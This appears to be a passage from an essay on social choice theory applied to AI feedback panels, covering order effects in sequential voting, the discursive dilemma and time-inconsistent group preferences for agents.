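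Some decisions about text have an order of this kind. For example, whether a rater wants a note on the limits of an opinion depends on whether the reply gives an opinion. If nobody's view about giving the opinion depends on the note, the panel should first decide whether to give the opinion. The co-signing panel's decisions have no such order. Whichever item comes first, all three raters need to know about the other two items before they can say whether they want it.

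Judging a reply sentence by sentence in reading order doesn't always work, because the value of an opening often depends on what follows. A rater can take earlier sentences into account, but a first sentence that promises three reasons is good only if three good reasons come next.

### How hard it is to find a useful order

Conitzer, Lang and Xia asked how easily a chair could exploit the order of the issues. They assumed she knows how each voter would vote on each issue, given any set of earlier results. Different orders can produce different outcomes, but finding the order she needs is NP-complete in most cases. She can therefore quickly check whether a particular order works by running through the votes, but no known method always finds one quickly.

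The proof starts from a hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Conitzer, Lang and Xia construct an election in which the final issue passes only if the order of the earlier votes traces such a route. A fast general method for controlling elections would therefore also find such routes quickly. The result holds whether the chair cares about one issue or the whole outcome and, in most versions, if she only wants to prevent an outcome. Her task becomes easy when every issue depends on at most one other and all voters share the same pattern of dependence, and she has no power if preferences are separable.

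Conitzer, Lang and Xia consider this difficulty an advantage of sequential voting, though they acknowledge that it concerns the worst case. It gives a panel of raters little protection. At any point in the voting, each item is in, out or undecided, so a vote on ten items has at most 3^10, or 59,049, possible situations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Even twenty items have only about 3.5 billion. For longer lists, simple trial and error may work in most elections even if no fast method works in all of them, and we can't tell from a hardness proof how common the hard elections are.

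More fundamentally, computational hardness only protects against someone looking for a particular result. If a developer puts the warning before the opinion on a labelling form because that seemed tidy, the order still affects which reply the panel chooses.

### Raters who anticipate later votes

In the co-signing example, order still affects the result when raters look ahead, but in a different way. Suppose the raters know one another's rankings and vote on the warning first. If they include it, the reply will contain the warning and the example, since raters 1 and 3 prefer that to the warning and the opinion. If they leave it out, everyone will want both the example and the opinion. Raters 2 and 3 prefer the second result, so they vote against the warning, even though rater 2's favourite reply contains one. The same reasoning applies whichever item comes first, so strategic raters always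 leave out the first item, whereas optimistic raters always include it.

Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, show that when strategic voters decide issues one at a time, the process works like a knockout tournament between complete outcomes. A Condorcet winner therefore always wins, which optimistic voting does not guarantee. When there is no Condorcet winner, the result can depend on the order of the issues. With four or more issues, there are preferences under which every possible outcome wins in some order.

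The result can also be very poor. Take ten yes-or-no items, which allow 1,024 replies, and a panel of at least 201 raters. In each of the ten votes, a majority prefers the winner to one rival. Some rater must therefore rank the winner above at least six of those ten rivals, but there is no stronger guarantee. Xia, Conitzer and Lang construct preferences under which even the most satisfied rater ranks the winner seventh from the bottom, and all raters prefer the same 969 other replies to it.

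Shuffling the items doesn't always help. With at least 2,048 raters, there are preferences under which the same reply wins in every order even though every rater places it among her bottom twelve. These preferences were deliberately constructed, however, and if worst-case hardness offers little protection against a chair, worst-case paradoxes offer just as little evidence about ordinary panels.

Combining judgments step by step works better if every rater considers earlier issues more important than later ones, and so prefers between two replies based on the first issue where they differ. Anticipating later decisions then doesn't change the result, and at least half the raters rank the winning reply in their top half. This suggests deciding the most important questions first, such as whether to answer at all, and the details last. This works only if the raters agree on which questions are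 most important.

### Revising votes and comparing whole replies

Kavner and colleagues consider a different remedy, in which people see the provisional result and may then change their votes one at a time. If the co-signing panel has provisionally included all three items, rater 1 can get a result she prefers by dropping her vote for the example. That leaves the warning and the opinion, her second choice, and nobody can then gain by changing a single vote. Had rater 2 moved first, she would have dropped the warning, leaving the example and the opinion. The result now depends on the order in which raters move rather than the order of the items. In simulations, Kavner and colleagues found that revision usually improved on the original result. Voters who knew the others' votes exactly often cycled through the same changes without settling, but voters who were slightly uncertain almost always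 reached a stable result.

Raters could also avoid the worst reply by comparing complete drafts, as they do in most training pipelines. But a reply with ten optional items has 1,024 possible versions, which is too many to compare, so something has to select a few for the raters.

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) shows how much that selection can matter, even when preferences are separable. In one example, seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine proposals, although a majority supports seven of the nine. Each voter dislikes five of the proposals, but not the same five. A panel could reject a draft in the same way and lose seven popular features. The paper also finds that voting on bundles produces a small benefit on average when nobody designs the packages to mislead.

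### Whether real preferences are separable

All this would matter less if people's preferences were mostly separable. Much research on elections assumes that they are, and Jones and colleagues call this a standard assumption. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, tested it with a 2004 survey of US citizens, which had 1,308 respondents in its first wave. Respondents answered questions such as whether taxes should go up or down. Later they answered the same question twice more, first supposing that the government cut education spending by 25%, then supposing that it raised this spending by 25%. A respondent with separable preferences should give the same answer all three times.

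Lacy and Niou conclude that a substantial portion of the public has nonseparable preferences on a variety of issues. The survey could easily have missed some of these preferences, because it paired each of its twelve issues with only one other. Careless answers would inflate the estimate, since someone who answers at random will appear to have nonseparable preferences. But carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. Lacy's *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two survey experiments in which nonseparable preferences explained why answers changed with the order of the questions, whereas people's level of political information did not.

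So the objection is doubtful even for politics, where taxes and schools are at least separate policies. It is even less plausible for a paragraph, whose sentences are supposed to work together. It is stronger for broad features such as accuracy or spelling, which a panel could reasonably vote on one by one.

Majority voting can produce bad results even when raters' preferences are separable. Suppose each rater in the co-signing example mildly likes two of the items and dislikes the third so strongly that she would rather have none than all three. Suppose also that these opinions don't depend on what else the reply contains. The raters' preferences are then separable, so the order of voting doesn't matter. But if each rater dislikes a different item, majorities will include all three, and every rater would have preferred the bare explanation.

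Lacy and Niou's design would transfer easily to text. If a reply had three optional items, one of them an example, a researcher could write all eight versions and show a rater the twelve pairs that differ in a single item, four for each item. If the rater wants the example in some versions and not in others, her preferences aren't separable. The researcher would need to repeat some comparisons without telling her, because raters often contradict themselves on near-identical material, and count reversals as evidence only if they exceed that level of inconsistency.

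Even when individual raters' preferences are linked, the order of voting may not change the panel's result, so the same raters should also rank all eight versions. A computer could then run the vote in all six orders and count how often the reply changes and how often every rater would have preferred a different one. Ordinary preference data aren't enough to answer these questions, because they usually record only one rater's choice between two drafts that differ in dozens of ways, not her view of any single difference.

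## Collective judgments that contradict one another

Raters say which reply they prefer, but they also judge claims, such as whether a statement is true or whether a rule applies to a case. Some of these claims are logically connected regardless of raters' preferences, as in the earlier example of the medicine that is safe for all adults. A group that votes on such claims one at a time can contradict itself even when each member's judgments are consistent.

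The standard example is a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and he breached it (Q).

| | P: valid contract? | Q: breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the court votes two to one for each premise and two to one against the conclusion that follows from them. The court's judgments therefore fail the second test of coherence.

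The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed that a court can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether its judges vote on the premises or on the conclusion, a problem known as the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, made the more general point that majority voting on linked claims can leave any group with contradictory views, which they called the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2012) argues that these are two separate problems and notes that later theory grew out of the discursive dilemma.

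The contradiction can be starker than in the court example. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each claim.

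*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), a study of how often such cases should arise, says it is unclear whether the paradox matters much in practice. It cites an earlier result by List that the probability of a contradiction can approach either 0 or 1, depending on the distribution of opinion. For example, suppose a large group judges two premises independently, and 60% accept each. Both premises then win a majority, but only 36% of members accept both, so a contradiction is almost certain. If 80% accept each premise, 64% accept both and a contradiction is very unlikely. The risk is greater for longer arguments. If 90% accept each of ten premises, only about 35% accept all ten, so raters who check a long argument step by step could approve every step by majority and still reject its conclusion. However, people who accept one premise of an argument are often more likely to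 accept the others, which reduces the risk.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit prove that majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (she accepts every claim or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from the claims she accepts). They want the group's judgments to have the same properties, and they place three conditions on the rule that combines the members' judgments.

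- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such members.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No rule meets all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. This holds for any group of two or more people whose agenda includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

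The court example shows why. Two of the three judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity require equal treatment for claims with equal support, so the court must accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, it has rejected the negation of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". That implies P, which the court did not accept. The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of members whose votes cancel out. In an even-numbered group, opinion can split equally between "P and Q" and its negation, so the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

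A two-thirds threshold, or any other that applies equally to every claim, can't rule out contradictory collective judgments without leaving some claims undecided. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most controversial condition. It resembles the condition in Arrow's theorem that Conitzer and colleagues suggest relaxing, since both prevent the group from using information about anything except the question it is deciding.

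### Letting earlier decisions bind later ones

A group can avoid contradicting itself by checking each new claim against what it has already accepted. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, working paper 2002, journal article 2004) analyses this procedure. The group takes the claims in some order, which List calls a decision path. If its earlier decisions imply that the next claim is true or false, it follows the implication and ignores the vote. Otherwise it decides by vote. List calls this rule priority to the past, and his first proposition is that its results are always consistent.

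The court's verdict now depends on the order of its questions.

| Order | Decided by vote | Forced by earlier decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Valid contract, breach | Liable | Liable |
| Contract, liability, breach | Valid contract, not liable | No breach | Not liable |
| Breach, liability, contract | Breach, not liable | No valid contract | Not liable |

Of the six possible orders, the court finds the defendant liable in the two that leave liability until last and clears him in the other four. In each order, it overrules one majority. The court's judgments are now consistent but depend on the order, so they pass the second test of coherence and fail the third.

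The procedure can even overrule a unanimous vote. In List's other group example, three members of a government are considering spending more on education, health and defence. Each member supports two of the increases, and each opposes a different one. All three oppose higher taxes, and all agree that making all three increases would require them. If they first rule out a tax rise, they can approve the increases for education and health but must then refuse the one for defence. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and commit themselves to a tax rise that none of them wants.

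List proves that changing the order in which a group considers claims can reverse its judgment on some claim if and only if its separate votes would contradict one another. Any contradictory set of claims includes some that imply a conclusion and others that imply its negation, and the ones considered first determine which the group accepts. If the separate votes are consistent but the group doesn't accept some claim that follows from them, the order can still affect whether it accepts a claim, but can't switch it from accepting a claim to accepting its negation.

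The same can happen to one person. In List's example, someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime, and that this would justify it. Two valid arguments from premises he finds plausible can therefore lead him to opposite conclusions. If he notices the conflict, he can resolve it by revising a belief. A group can't resolve a conflict so easily, because each member's views may already be consistent. List shows that if a group combines judgments claim by claim, gives members equal weight, allows them to hold any consistent set of views and reaches a decision on every claim, no voting rule can guarantee that the order in which it considers the claims won't affect the result.

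People can also manipulate a result that depends on the order of votes. An agenda setter who wants more defence spending would leave taxes until last. Fixing the order removes the agenda setter's power, but members may still have a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose the government has ruled out a tax rise and approved education, and the member who favours health and defence cares most about defence. She can vote against health to leave room for defence to pass. List proves that under majority voting, no member can gain by misreporting her views if order makes no difference to the result, provided she never prefers an outcome further from her views to a closer one.

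### A model that continues its own text

A language model writing a reply is in a similar position to List's group, because each new token depends on the text it has already written. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord owes her money for breaking their lease, and three raters disagree in the same way as the judges. If the model has already written that the lease is valid and that the landlord broke it, the natural next sentence is that he owes her money. If it opened by telling her that he owes nothing, it will tend to give a reason, such as a defect in the lease. A model that followed the majority at each sentence, while staying consistent with its earlier text, could thus give opposite advice depending on whether it put the answer or the reasons first, so even a style instruction to put the answer first could change the advice.

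The comparison is limited because generating text one token at a time doesn't force a new sentence to agree with earlier ones, and models can contradict themselves. They can also correct what they wrote earlier, which is closer to priority to the present, a rule that List mentions but doesn't analyse, in which the group accepts the new claim and revises earlier ones to fit. So a model's early sentences can influence its later ones without giving it the guarantee of consistency that List's group gets.

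### Choosing an order, or voting on less

Peleg and Zamir (2017), in *Sequential aggregation of judgments*, are more optimistic about sequential voting. Their procedure is essentially List's, with majority voting on any claim that earlier decisions leave open, but they impose weaker requirements on it. They take the order of issues as given, thinking of a parliament or cabinet that must deal with issues as they arise. They also weaken List's independence condition so that the group's judgment on an issue can depend on members' judgments on relevant earlier issues. The procedure then gives complete and consistent judgments while treating all members equally.

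*Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure* (Peleg and Zamir, 2018) proves that the sequential majority procedure is the only one that satisfies a particular set of five conditions. One of these, independence of past deliberations, requires each decision to depend only on the group's earlier decisions and the members' views on the present issue, not on how members voted on earlier issues. Text works in much the same way, because a sentence that won by two votes to one looks the same as one that everyone supported. A doubtful premise can therefore constrain the rest of a reply as much as a certain one.

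These results don't refute List's. Peleg and Zamir acknowledge that different orders produce different judgments, and that members can still manipulate the result when the order is fixed. If the court votes on the contract, then the breach, then liability, judge 2 can clear the defendant by dishonestly voting that there was no breach. They offer a reasonable procedure for a group that already has a good order. They argue that every problem has a natural order, and that a court should settle the premises before the verdict.

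That amounts to premise-based voting, in which the group votes only on the premises and derives everything else. List and Pettit show that this produces no contradictions if the premises are logically independent, but they doubt that a group will always agree on which claims are the premises. A judge who is confident that the defendant isn't liable, for example, could treat that as a reason to doubt that there was a breach. Premise-based voting would also make the three employees give up their pay rise against the wishes of all three.

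Conclusion-based voting, in which the group votes only on the verdict, would protect the employees but leave the group with no view on the premises. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that this may be enough in law but is unacceptable for judgment aggregation in general. Having no view on the premises would be awkward for a chatbot, which usually has to explain its answers. Two judges would clear the defendant, one because there was no contract and the other because there was no breach, so neither explanation has majority support.

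List considers three other ways out. The group could raise the threshold for accepting a claim. Suppose it votes on k claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, and accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. At least one member must then agree with everything the group accepts, and since that member's views are consistent, the group's must be too. The court votes on three claims, so each would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three judges. With ten claims, each would need more than 90%. Many claims would remain undecided, which List and Pettit think would paralyse most groups. This may be less of a problem for a chatbot, which can often tell the user that people disagree.

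Alternatively, the group could let one member decide everything, which is consistent but ignores everyone else. Or its members' views might happen to fit a pattern that List calls unidimensional alignment, in which the members can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every claim, so its judgments are as consistent as hers. The three judges can't be lined up this way, because judge 1 would have to be in the middle for the votes on the premises but at one end for the vote on liability. List considers unidimensional alignment a promising solution, but leaves open how often real groups fit the pattern.

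### What contradictions and cycles have in common

The court's votes are the same as those of the filing-cabinet panel, whose three raters ranked the replies ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Question for the court | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the panel | A better than B? | B better than C? | A better than C? |
| Judge 1 or rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 or rater 2 | no | yes | no |
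| Judge 3 or rater 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In both cases, anyone who answers yes to the first two questions must answer yes to the third. This follows from contract law for the court, and for the panel from the rule that a consistent ranking has no cycles. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) uses this similarity to give a general definition of a paradox as a case where every voter's answers satisfy some constraint but the majority's answers break it. The bakery reply also fits this definition, since the constraint there is that at least one of the three sentences contains a warning.

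Grandi also shows that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting can never break a constraint that is equivalent to a list of conditions each involving at most two questions, but it can break any other constraint. For example, suppose a reply that gives a dose must also give a warning. To break this condition, one majority would have to vote for the dose and another against the warning. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have broken the condition herself. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so majority voting can break conditions that can't be reduced to pairs of questions.

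Developers could use this result when they design a labelling form. They can safely let raters vote on the dose and the warning separately if that condition is the only one that matters. Separate votes aren't safe for a conclusion that rests on two independent premises, or for a limit of two out of three optional items. A well-argued reply is likely to contain many such constraints. The theorem covers only whether constraints are broken, so a reply could satisfy them all and still be one that nobody likes.

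### Principles and verdicts

Developers face a similar choice between premises and conclusions when they ask the public how a model should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered people's views on general principles through Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a written constitution and trained a model to follow it. Halpern and colleagues explain that raters in standard human feedback judge concrete outputs instead. The two approaches could give different results even if they asked the same people and each person's judgments were consistent.

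Suppose raters judge a principle (the model should fully answer any question about a legal activity), a factual claim (opening the filing cabinet is legal), and a verdict (the model should fully answer this request). If they split as the three judges did, a model trained on their judgments of the principle and the factual claim would answer, while one trained on their verdicts would not. A model trained on all three might endorse the principle when asked about it and then decline the request.

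Principles are rarely this strict. More often, raters weigh several criteria against each other, and their collective judgments can still contradict one another. The example below adapts Grandi's version of the Ostrogorski paradox, which was originally about voters choosing between political parties. Five raters compare replies X and Y, and each prefers the reply she thinks is better on most criteria.

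| | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Rater 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| Rater 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Rater 4 | X | X | X | X |
| Rater 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X | X | X | Y |

X wins on every criterion by three votes to two, but Y wins overall by the same margin. The model would therefore learn to prefer X if raters were asked about the criteria, and Y if they were asked for an overall choice.

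*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, is the closest thing to a test of this on real raters. The researchers asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four replies to each of up to 20 contested prompts. Participants then rated criteria for a good reply and could add their own. The researchers turned these ratings into a scoring guide for each prompt and tested the guides on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with both returning and new participants. The guides agreed with the crowd's overall ranking on about 75% of pairs of replies, and with individual raters' choices a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

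The crowd's criteria and its verdicts mostly agreed, but differed on about a quarter of pairs. Some or all of these differences may have causes other than a paradox, such as missing or badly worded criteria, or new participants who wanted different things. The agreement may also look stronger than it is, because participants rated the criteria after ranking the original replies and may partly have been justifying their earlier choices.

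The criteria often conflicted. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was that it should give relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version of each guide, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. This resembles priority to the past, except that the strongest opinions take precedence instead of the earliest decisions. The shorter guides matched the crowd's ranking about as well as the full ones, at 76%. But Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these guides often reflect the dominant perspectives among the participants.

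A single rater's stated principles can also fail to match their verdicts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset who had stated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and safety, and then rated model responses. People who cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. But they didn't favour responses that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measures of it. Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, predicted ratings at least as well as those measures did.

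*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that people may also endorse abstract principles, such as "respect autonomy", without having a considered view of them. It proposes using forced trade-offs to test whether such endorsements predict concrete judgments. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) found that factuality was an important factor when participants chose between whole constitutions, but ranked only tenth when they rated 20 principles one at a time. A principle, like a sentence in a reply, may be hard to value without knowing what accompanies it.

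Developers can also revise the principles when they conflict with what people want. OpenAI did this after surveying over 1,000 people for *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and the company changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. This is like the court reconsidering a premise because the verdict seems wrong.

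None of these studies shows how often consistent raters produce contradictory majority judgments. To measure this, researchers would need to have the same people compare the same responses on each criterion and overall, then exclude anyone whose overall choice didn't follow from their judgments on the criteria. PRISM lacks these data because its participants rated the qualities of only the response they had scored highest.

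## Groups that change their plans over time

A group can also be inconsistent by abandoning its own plans. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself, is writing software under the direction of a panel of raters. On Monday the panel decides that the agent should add one more feature that day and start tidying the code on Tuesday. On Tuesday the panel asks for another feature and puts off the tidying until Wednesday. A customer complaint might justify the change, but if nothing has happened except that a day has passed, the panel fails the fourth test of coherence.

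Economists call a decision-maker time consistent if the plan she judges best today for tomorrow still seems best to her when tomorrow comes. A group can lack this property even when every member has it, because some members are more patient than others.

### A plan that never starts

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two competing objectives, work and play. Here each objective belongs to one of two raters who direct the same agent. In each period the agent either works or plays. The first rater values a period of play at 0.5, and the second values a period of work at 0.3. Each rater also has a discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each period of delay. It is 0.5 for the first rater and 0.9 for the second, so the second is much more patient.

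| Plan | Value to the play rater | Value to the work rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one period and work from then on, so the agent plays. In the next period it faces the same plans with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is by far the worst of the four plans, even though in every period it took the first step of the best plan.

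Viewed from today, play scores higher than work for today (0.5 to 0.3), but work scores higher than play for tomorrow (0.27 to 0.25), and its lead widens after that. When tomorrow arrives, play leads 0.5 to 0.3 again. One rater always wants play and the other always wants work, but the total changes because delay shrinks the play rater's part of it faster than the work rater's.

### Why fixed weights fail

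Pitis asks whether another way of combining the raters' values would do better than adding them up. He proves that no method satisfies all of the following conditions if there are at least three possible courses of action and none is a random mixture of the other two.

1. Rationality. The preferences of each person, and of the group, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under risk. They rank all options without cycles, they don't reverse when the same third option is mixed into both sides of a comparison, and they change gradually as probabilities change.
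2. Time consistency. Each person and the group judge tomorrow's options today as they will judge them tomorrow.
3. Pareto indifference. If every person is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
4. Unrestricted domain. The method works for any preferences that satisfy the first two conditions, including those of people with different discount factors.
5. Sensitivity. Each person's preferences can affect the group's.

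Under the first and third conditions, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 applies. If the individuals and the group are rational in this sense, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's value for any option must be a weighted sum of the members' values plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation. For two people, V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂.

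The group can then be time-consistent only if the raters discount at the same rate. Take two possible futures, both starting tomorrow, such that rater 1 is indifferent between them and rater 2 isn't. The group's preference between them comes entirely from rater 2. Her preference is weaker today than it will be tomorrow by her discount factor, and the group's must be weaker by the same amount, so the group has to discount at rater 2's rate. There are also futures between which only rater 2 is indifferent, and by the same argument the group has to discount at rater 1's rate, so the two rates must be equal.

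Pitis notes that if everyone has the same discount factor, the conflict disappears and a fixed weighted sum works. When discount factors differ, he recommends giving up an assumption that isn't on the list, which is that the group's preferences depend only on its present situation and not on how it got there. Such preferences and rewards are called Markovian.

### Weights that remember

Pitis fixes this by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every period. In the example both weights start at 1, so after one period of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. These two values are the last two totals in the table minus the 0.5 of play that the first rater has already enjoyed. The new weights continue the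 evaluation that the group began in the first period, and the agent needs to store only one extra number for each person.

The drawback of time consistency is that power shifts steadily toward the more patient raters. After ten periods, the work rater's weight is about 357 times the play rater's. The first period's preferences also bind every later period, which Pitis calls a first-period dictatorship. He thinks this is a strong reason not to insist on time consistency over long horizons, since people's preferences change and they shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

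His compromise, historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back toward the group's current ones at each step. He tests it on a version of the example in which the group gradually comes to value playing once every ten periods. With no memory of earlier weights, the agent plays for five periods before settling into the new routine, for a value of 2.635 by the standards of the first period. With a long but fading memory (a setting of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect memory), it plays once, works for 23 periods and then adopts the new routine, for a value of 3.163. With perfect memory, the value would be 3.200, but the agent would never adopt the new routine. Giving up a little consistency therefore lowers the value only slightly by first-period standards, mainly because those standards give so little weight to the distant future.

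### Averaging and voting don't help

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, the economists Jackson and Yariv (2011) found a similar conflict in groups whose members all share one stream of benefits. In one example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. The couple choose whichever option has the higher total after adding their discounted benefits. Offered 10 units of benefit today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because its total is 20 and the other's is 19.5. If both offers come a day later, they prefer to wait for the 15, because its total is 13.35 and the other's is 13. Jackson and Yariv prove that a weighted sum always produces this present bias when discount factors differ.

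They also prove more broadly that any formula for the group's value that is time consistent in their sense and respects unanimous preferences must use exactly one member's discount factor. If the members' discount factors all differ, that member is a dictator. The following example, with numbers adapted from theirs, shows what goes wrong if a group uses the average instead. An agent can follow one of three plans for a three-week project, each delivering a certain amount of useful work per week. Rater 1 cares only about the first week, rater 2 counts each week half as much as the one before, and rater 3 counts all weeks equally.

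| Plan | Work delivered in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late push | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early push | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose first that the panel consists only of raters 1 and 3, whose discount factors are 0 and 1. Both prefer the late push to the steady plan. If the panel used their average discount factor, 0.5, it would value the plans as rater 2 does and choose the steady one. It would keep to its plans but fail the fifth test, because it would choose a plan that both raters rank below the late push.

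Majority voting among the three raters produces a cycle. Raters 1 and 3 prefer the late push to the steady plan, raters 1 and 2 prefer the early push to the late one, and raters 2 and 3 prefer the steady plan to the early push. The rater with median patience loses one of these votes, even though the raters differ in only one number. If preferences were single-peaked, the median voter would decide every vote. Jackson and Yariv prove that cycles can arise whenever no majority shares the same discount factor, provided the range of available plans is wide enough.

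Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be time consistent without a dictator. They point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also requires time invariance, meaning that the group evaluates the future the same way at every date. Without that requirement, a group can keep to its plans if its members' weights shift in proportion to their discount factors, the rule Pitis also proposes. The theorem therefore shows only that a group whose members differ in patience can't both keep to its plans and satisfy time invariance.

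The laboratory evidence is also disputed. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked subjects to act as planners for groups with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the planners were present-biased and fewer than 2% were time consistent. But Millner and Heal object that the planners made one-off choices between fixed streams of benefits. No planner could change a plan after its first stage had been carried out, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending whose data clearly conflicted with fixed weights but often fitted weights that shift over time. Some real groups may therefore take more account of their past than the simple models assume.

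### When raters expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights fail when people disagree about what will happen, even if nobody discounts the future.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

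No fixed weighting can produce that policy. With roughly equal weights, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, that person always gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that every fixed weighting leaves at least one of the two people worse off, by that person's own estimate, than the bet does.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) give the general rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. To meet that standard, a policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting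 it scores 20. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

Desai and colleagues tried this in a simulation of an agent crossing a frozen lake on behalf of two people, each with a different goal. Person 1 believed that every move would succeed, and person 2 believed that one in five would slip. The agent first headed for person 2's goal. No move slipped, and after eight moves the agent turned toward person 1's goal. Person 1's weight had by then grown about sixfold relative to person 2's (1 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ 6). In a second run, moves could slip and the first one did, so person 1's weight immediately fell to zero.

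The turn on the ice passes the fourth test because the agent had learned something and both people had accepted in advance how it would respond, though to an observer it would look like an abandoned plan. Person 2, who lost out, sharply lowered her estimate of her prospects once the agent turned, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that people in her position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

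A more basic problem is that Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, less than the 20 they would get from splitting it. Whatever the true probability is, their total falls from 40 to 30. Pitis similarly objects that the result is bad for the group when the agent is better informed than the people it serves, and he would prefer to reconcile their beliefs first. Reconciling beliefs first seems right for most panels of raters. Critch and Russell assume that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but raters who work separately have never shared theirs. It would also be odd for a rater to lose her say over how cautious an agent should be because she was wrong about whether a piece of software would crash.

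### Short replies and long tasks

Pitis's conflict depends on a condition allowing any mixture of discount factors, which doesn't hold for a single short reply. The user reads the whole reply within a minute or so, and no rater thinks its last sentence matters less because it arrives twenty seconds after the first. If all the raters effectively have a discount factor of 1, the conflict doesn't arise. Usually, nothing happens between the first sentence and the last that could prove one rater's beliefs right, either. Raters who vote sentence by sentence may still abandon a promise made in the opening, but the cause would be linked choices or a majority cycle rather than impatience.

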